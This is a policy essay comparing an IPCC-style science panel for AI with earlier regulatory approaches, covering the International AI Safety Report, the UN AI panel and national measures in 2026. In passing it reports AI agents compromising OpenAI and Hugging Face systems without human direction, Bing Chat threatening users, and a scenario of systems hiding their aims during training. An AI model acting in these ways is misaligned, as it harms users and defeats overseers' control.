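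Norman Lewis, a writer for the British magazine Spiked, expected an AI panel to entrench exaggerated fears. In *AI hysteria is out of control* (October 2023), he argued that experts were the main source of alarm about AI, so putting them in charge of the facts would make things worse. He called the IPCC a "debate-ender" and predicted that an AI panel would move the argument out of public view, into the offices of technology companies and government agencies.

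His history is doubtful, because some of the American officials who backed the IPCC wanted to restrain climate activists. He also wrote that Suleyman and Schmidt's panel would regulate AI, though they had ruled that out. But he was right that the choice of experts matters. Casper and colleagues agree, but fear the opposite bias. They cite Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), who found that most of the computer science academics they studied had worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Casper and colleagues expect such ties to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms.

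### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and acting too late the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on weak evidence may impose rules that don't work and are hard to remove, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may happen first. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, likewise warned that governments may lose the chance to act if they wait for clear evidence.

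The problem is most serious for loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast and systems commonly hide their real aims during training. In that case, waiting until the danger was obvious might leave too little time for the technical research and institution-building needed to deal with it. But preparation also has drawbacks, and the danger may never arise.

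The strong version resolves the dilemma by accepting the risk of acting too late. Accepting that risk may be reasonable when a rule would be expensive and hard to reverse, such as a ban on training systems above a certain size. It is much less reasonable for a duty to report accidents, which governments could repeal if it proved useless.

### Where AI differs from climate

AI changes much faster than the climate. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Experts could still be arguing about one generation of systems when the next one appears, which weakens the case for waiting until they agree. But rules also go out of date quickly, which strengthens the case for having a panel, though it would have to work faster than the IPCC. Most participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised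 wanted important new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, to trigger updated risk estimates.

A few companies also hold much of the evidence. They know which data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models performed in internal tests. They have more capable systems than the ones they offer the public. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on what went wrong. A panel that reviews published research cannot learn much from such a case.

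This difference weakens the case for putting science first more than any other, because a panel may need disclosure rules before it can do its job. There are precedents for such rules. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes how a UN body can collect and compare states' reports when an international agreement requires them to monitor a risk. The World Health Organization does this for epidemics and the IAEA for nuclear risks. But companies may be franker with a body that cannot punish them. The workshop participants mentioned an American system for reporting aviation safety problems, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to give their data directly to regulators.

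Some of the danger comes from AI systems that nobody has built yet. Governments also acted on forecasts in climate policy, but forecasts about AI are harder to test. Jackson and colleagues point out that insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods. There are no such records for an AI catastrophe, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. Experts may therefore not agree on the size of the hazard in time, which is a reason not to make their agreement a condition for creating an agency. This uncertainty also makes strict limits harder to justify. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider it meaningless to put a probability on the risk from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to learn from.

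Finally, almost every country emits greenhouse gases, but very few develop leading AI models. About 65 per cent of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24 per cent from China, according to figures in Bengio and colleagues. An agreement between those two governments would cover most of what an agency needed to inspect, even without a worldwide consensus. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for the two governments to start negotiating immediately and establish an initial International AI Agency by 2028.

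The small number of developers therefore weakens the case for putting science first, but it also lets either government block an agreement. If training costs keep falling, more countries will be able to build powerful systems and negotiations will become harder. Countries without leading developers have the most to gain from a panel, since they have few other ways to check what the companies tell them.

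### The climate timetable applied to AI

The following illustration, which is not a forecast, takes the intervals between the creation of the IPCC in 1988 and the main steps in climate policy and applies them to an AI panel created in 2025.

| Step | Years after the IPCC | Same interval from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments sign a framework convention | 4 | 2029 |
| Governments agree on binding targets | 9 | 2034 |
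| The targets take effect | 17 | 2042 |

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged three paths for AI plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or stop, for instance because developers run short of data or energy. A treaty signed in 2029 would then deal with systems fairly similar to those its negotiators knew, and the timetable might be tolerable. If progress continued at its recent pace, the treaty would arrive after years of rapid improvement, and governments would still need another five years to agree on binding targets. Finally, AI could begin to speed up AI research, making progress accelerate dramatically. The most important changes could then come before governments had signed anything.

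The later dates fall well outside the period that the three scenarios cover. OpenAI's leaders thought AI might overtake experts within ten years, a period that would end in 2033, one year before the binding targets.

Climate policy moved slowly, but governments took only two and a half years to get from the ozone convention to binding limits. A panel-first approach to AI could also move faster than the table suggests, though its supporters would need to explain what would make governments act quickly.

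### Building assessment and rules together

Governments could also develop scientific assessment and rules at the same time, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. Casper and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to introduce the labels sooner, because they provide information that people don't yet have.

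They list 15 goals for AI rules of this kind. The rules could require developers to register their most advanced models, pay for independent risk assessments, document how much computing power they use and report serious incidents. Governments could protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study the risks. Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025 and found that only the EU had enacted a requirement to report incidents. Since then, according to Bengio and colleagues, several jurisdictions have begun to collect more evidence through such rules, though it is too early to tell how useful the rules are.

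Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for required disclosure. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect could be used against them in court. Such advice gives companies a reason not to write down what they know about their own risks, which could leave a panel with less evidence to review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that carefully designed policy can speed up the science that later policy depends on.

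Companies may object that the paperwork is a burden, or that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. If stricter rules followed, the evidence in the reports would have persuaded policymakers, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

Most of these proposals are for national governments. An international version could require states to report their largest training projects and serious incidents. A small inspectorate would check the reports, and a panel would use the results to advise on what to measure next.

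The drawback of this approach is that governments would have to agree on more at the start. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring to be "highly difficult" between rival powers, although they think the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest. Governments that would nominate scientists to a panel may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Willing countries could still begin by adopting reporting rules among themselves, which would give the panel better evidence to present to the countries that refused.

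## What have AI's science panels changed?

Two assessment bodies for AI now exist. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the UN AI panel in August 2025. Their experts agree that AI is advancing faster than researchers' ability to test it. But the United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposed the UN panel, and neither body's work has led to international rules. In 2026 the American government restricted some AI models on its own authority, and the heads of two leading AI companies called for regulators that could block unsafe models.

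### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the resulting report. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, run its secretariat. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts, but the writers control the text and no government has to approve it. Bengio and colleagues list China, India and the European Union, but not the United States, among those that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the report.

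The January 2025 and February 2026 editions have the same aim and sort risks into the same three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. The second is narrower and drops the first's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

The evidence had also changed. In a year, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete had grown from those that take a programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In 2026, economists still disagreed about how far AI would reduce employment, and it was still unclear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity.

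### A UN panel without a plenary

The General Assembly created the UN AI panel by consensus, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's reports. Guterres then recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. When the Assembly voted on them in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

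Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese, though all serve in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

Like the IPCC, the UN AI panel reviews existing research and does not prescribe policy. But it reports every year, and between reports it can publish short thematic briefs, which get less scientific review. A plenary of all member governments decides the IPCC's procedures. The UN AI panel has no plenary, and the UN does not review or approve its findings, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot build agreement on some of the uses that would worry rival governments most.

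Governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

The UN AI panel's design makes it fast but leaves out the direct government participation that Ripert, the climate negotiator, valued in the IPCC. Some members of the AI panel come from government, but they do not represent their countries.

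### The preliminary report and its critics

In its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI's capabilities were growing faster than anyone could measure or govern them. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and evidence is growing that they sometimes don't. The panel also described benefits, such as in India, where AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that can cause blindness.

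The members described the report as a "broad consensus" and did not expect everyone to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised that phrase a week later in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel, so this was not an objection to having one. They argued that the panel was supposed to document disagreements as well as agreement, but had smoothed them over. They also objected that the panel warned about developers testing their own systems but relied heavily on developers' evidence. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests.

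The complaint about disagreement is mostly fair, because readers cannot tell which of the report's conclusions the panel's members disputed. A government that wanted to reject a finding could claim that some members had doubts, and nobody outside the panel could check. The panel did report conflicting evidence on jobs. Employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

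Governments are partly to blame for the new panel's lack of rules on conflicts of interest. The IPCC's plenary of governments sets such rules, but the UN resolution did not say how the new panel should adopt its procedures.

Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could filter the panel's reports. The UN partly answered that question in September when it said that it does not approve the findings, although it did not present the statement as a reply. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest among panel members after Byline Times, a British outlet, investigated links between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

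Even the panel's definition of AI drew criticism. It describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and does not mention the people who build them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, contrasts it with a 2019 OECD definition, which referred to "human-defined objectives". He fears that lawmakers will copy the panel's wording and lose sight of who is responsible, but acknowledges that elsewhere in the report the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment.

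### A brief on a real incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. Less than three months later, on 21 September, the panel published its first thematic brief on the incident. The IPCC takes far longer to complete an assessment.

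Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control: an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it do so. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It describes safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any.

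In February, Bengio and colleagues had written in the Safety Report that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. The two bodies do not quite contradict each other, because they define loss of control differently. In the Safety Report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel's definition is broader, covering any situation where humans cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Governments that wanted a rule against loss of control would have to choose one of these definitions or write their own.

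The panel could write the brief because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed what happened and METR, which evaluates AI systems, had investigated independently. The panel's members noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. That is a strong argument for international incident reporting, which would also provide more evidence for later assessments.

### How much do the scientists agree?

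The two reports agree that serious hazards exist and that the available tests are inadequate. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai credits the UN panel with "a high degree of scientific consensus" on several core issues. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), participants in a July 2026 expert discussion thought that views of AI risk were converging across international forums, partly because of the two reports.

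However, the agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second is not a fully independent check on the first. Bengio chairs both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field.

Neither body has produced agreement on the size or timing of the most serious risks, or recommended a level at which governments should act. The experts' agreement on measurement is mainly about what they cannot yet do. A verification agency could use that finding to avoid promising too much, but it would still have to work out what its inspectors should measure.

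The pace of AI progress also limits how long any agreement stays useful. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. Quick briefs are therefore a sensible addition, even if they receive less review.

### Did the main governments accept the results?

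China voted for the UN panel and nominated an adviser to the Safety Report. The United States has been much less willing to take part. It matters more than any other country because it has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with China's 15 per cent.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". Yet Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) also records that the United States signed the summit's declaration, which refers to voluntary and non-binding cooperation. China also signed it.

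The United States seems to object to international authority more than to any scientific finding. It voted against appointing the panel's members almost five months before the panel published anything. Firmer science may therefore not remove its objection.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the preliminary report came out. At the report's launch, Guterres had told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). But the meeting produced no binding commitments. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs published a summary of the discussions, which covered themes such as children's rights and unequal access to AI. According to EJIL: Talk!, governments shared little beyond a wish for wider access to the technology and the means to govern it. For instance, the European Union wanted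 AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights.

Consultations for the dialogue also showed different priorities. Governments' top priority was building countries' capacity to use and govern AI, whereas nearly every other group's was safety. A panel cannot settle that difference with better evidence on risk, because many governments are more worried about being left behind.

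One proposal from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to connect existing national and regional efforts. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that the dialogue would not create an international regulator and could not bind the United States or China. Costa Rica suggested a practical goal for 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. These would help a future agency, whose inspectors would need records they could compare.

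The next dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027, when the panel will present its first full report. The dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, but the panel's members serve until February 2029. Unless the General Assembly extends the dialogue, the panel could have no dialogue to report to for its last 21 months.

### Did rules follow?

The International AI Safety Report has had some effect within both of the leading AI countries. According to participants in a discussion that Brookings summarised, the public reporting provisions in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, draw partly on the report. The participants also said that the report's three groups of risks appear in Chinese AI law and influence which risks the authorities track. However, the American example is a state law, and the federal government has kept its distance.

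No international limits or inspections have followed. It is too early to hold this against the UN panel, which published its first report only five months ago. Governments signed the climate convention almost four years after creating the IPCC.

### What happened without a consensus?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which AI developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, and Tucker and colleagues criticise the government for imposing and reversing it at its own discretion, without a process set out in law.

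The freeze shows that a government can act against an AI model before experts agree on how dangerous it is. It also gives some support to those who worry about hasty rules. Anthropic had to negotiate the models' release with no established procedure, and OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners, hoping to avoid the same treatment. A scientific panel might have helped the government judge the models, but clear legal powers and an agreed test would have helped more.

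Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes his July proposal for an American standards body, funded by the industry and answerable to the US government. He hoped it would be running before the end of the year. Companies would at first voluntarily submit their most advanced models for tests of dangerous abilities, up to 30 days before release. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models from any country could be required to pass them before being sold in the United States.

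In 2023 Hassabis wanted to begin with something like the IPCC. His new plan still has stages, but it moves to the next one when the tests work and does not require scientists to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. This is close to the most plausible form of the strong version, which requires agreement on measurement, except that Hassabis would set up the testing body first and let it develop the tests.

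Amodei, who signed the IPAIS proposal in 2023, now wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe AI models. His plan and Hassabis's both call for national regulators, and the June order and the freeze were also national measures, so none of them shows that governments could agree on an international agency. A national body could still develop methods that international inspectors later adopt, and access to the American market would give foreign companies a reason to cooperate. But China would be unlikely to accept an American regulator's verdict as neutral.

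In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. No Western country joined. The organisation is meant to promote cooperation on AI, but participants in the Brookings discussion saw few clear commitments in it. So governments can found an international AI body without waiting for scientific consensus, at least when members commit to little.

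The British proposal of November 2026 is more ambitious. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. It is so far only a proposal and does not amount to a verification agency. But if governments accepted independent checks, they would have to decide who carries them out. Britain would be raising that question while its AI Security Institute continues to help produce the International AI Safety Report.
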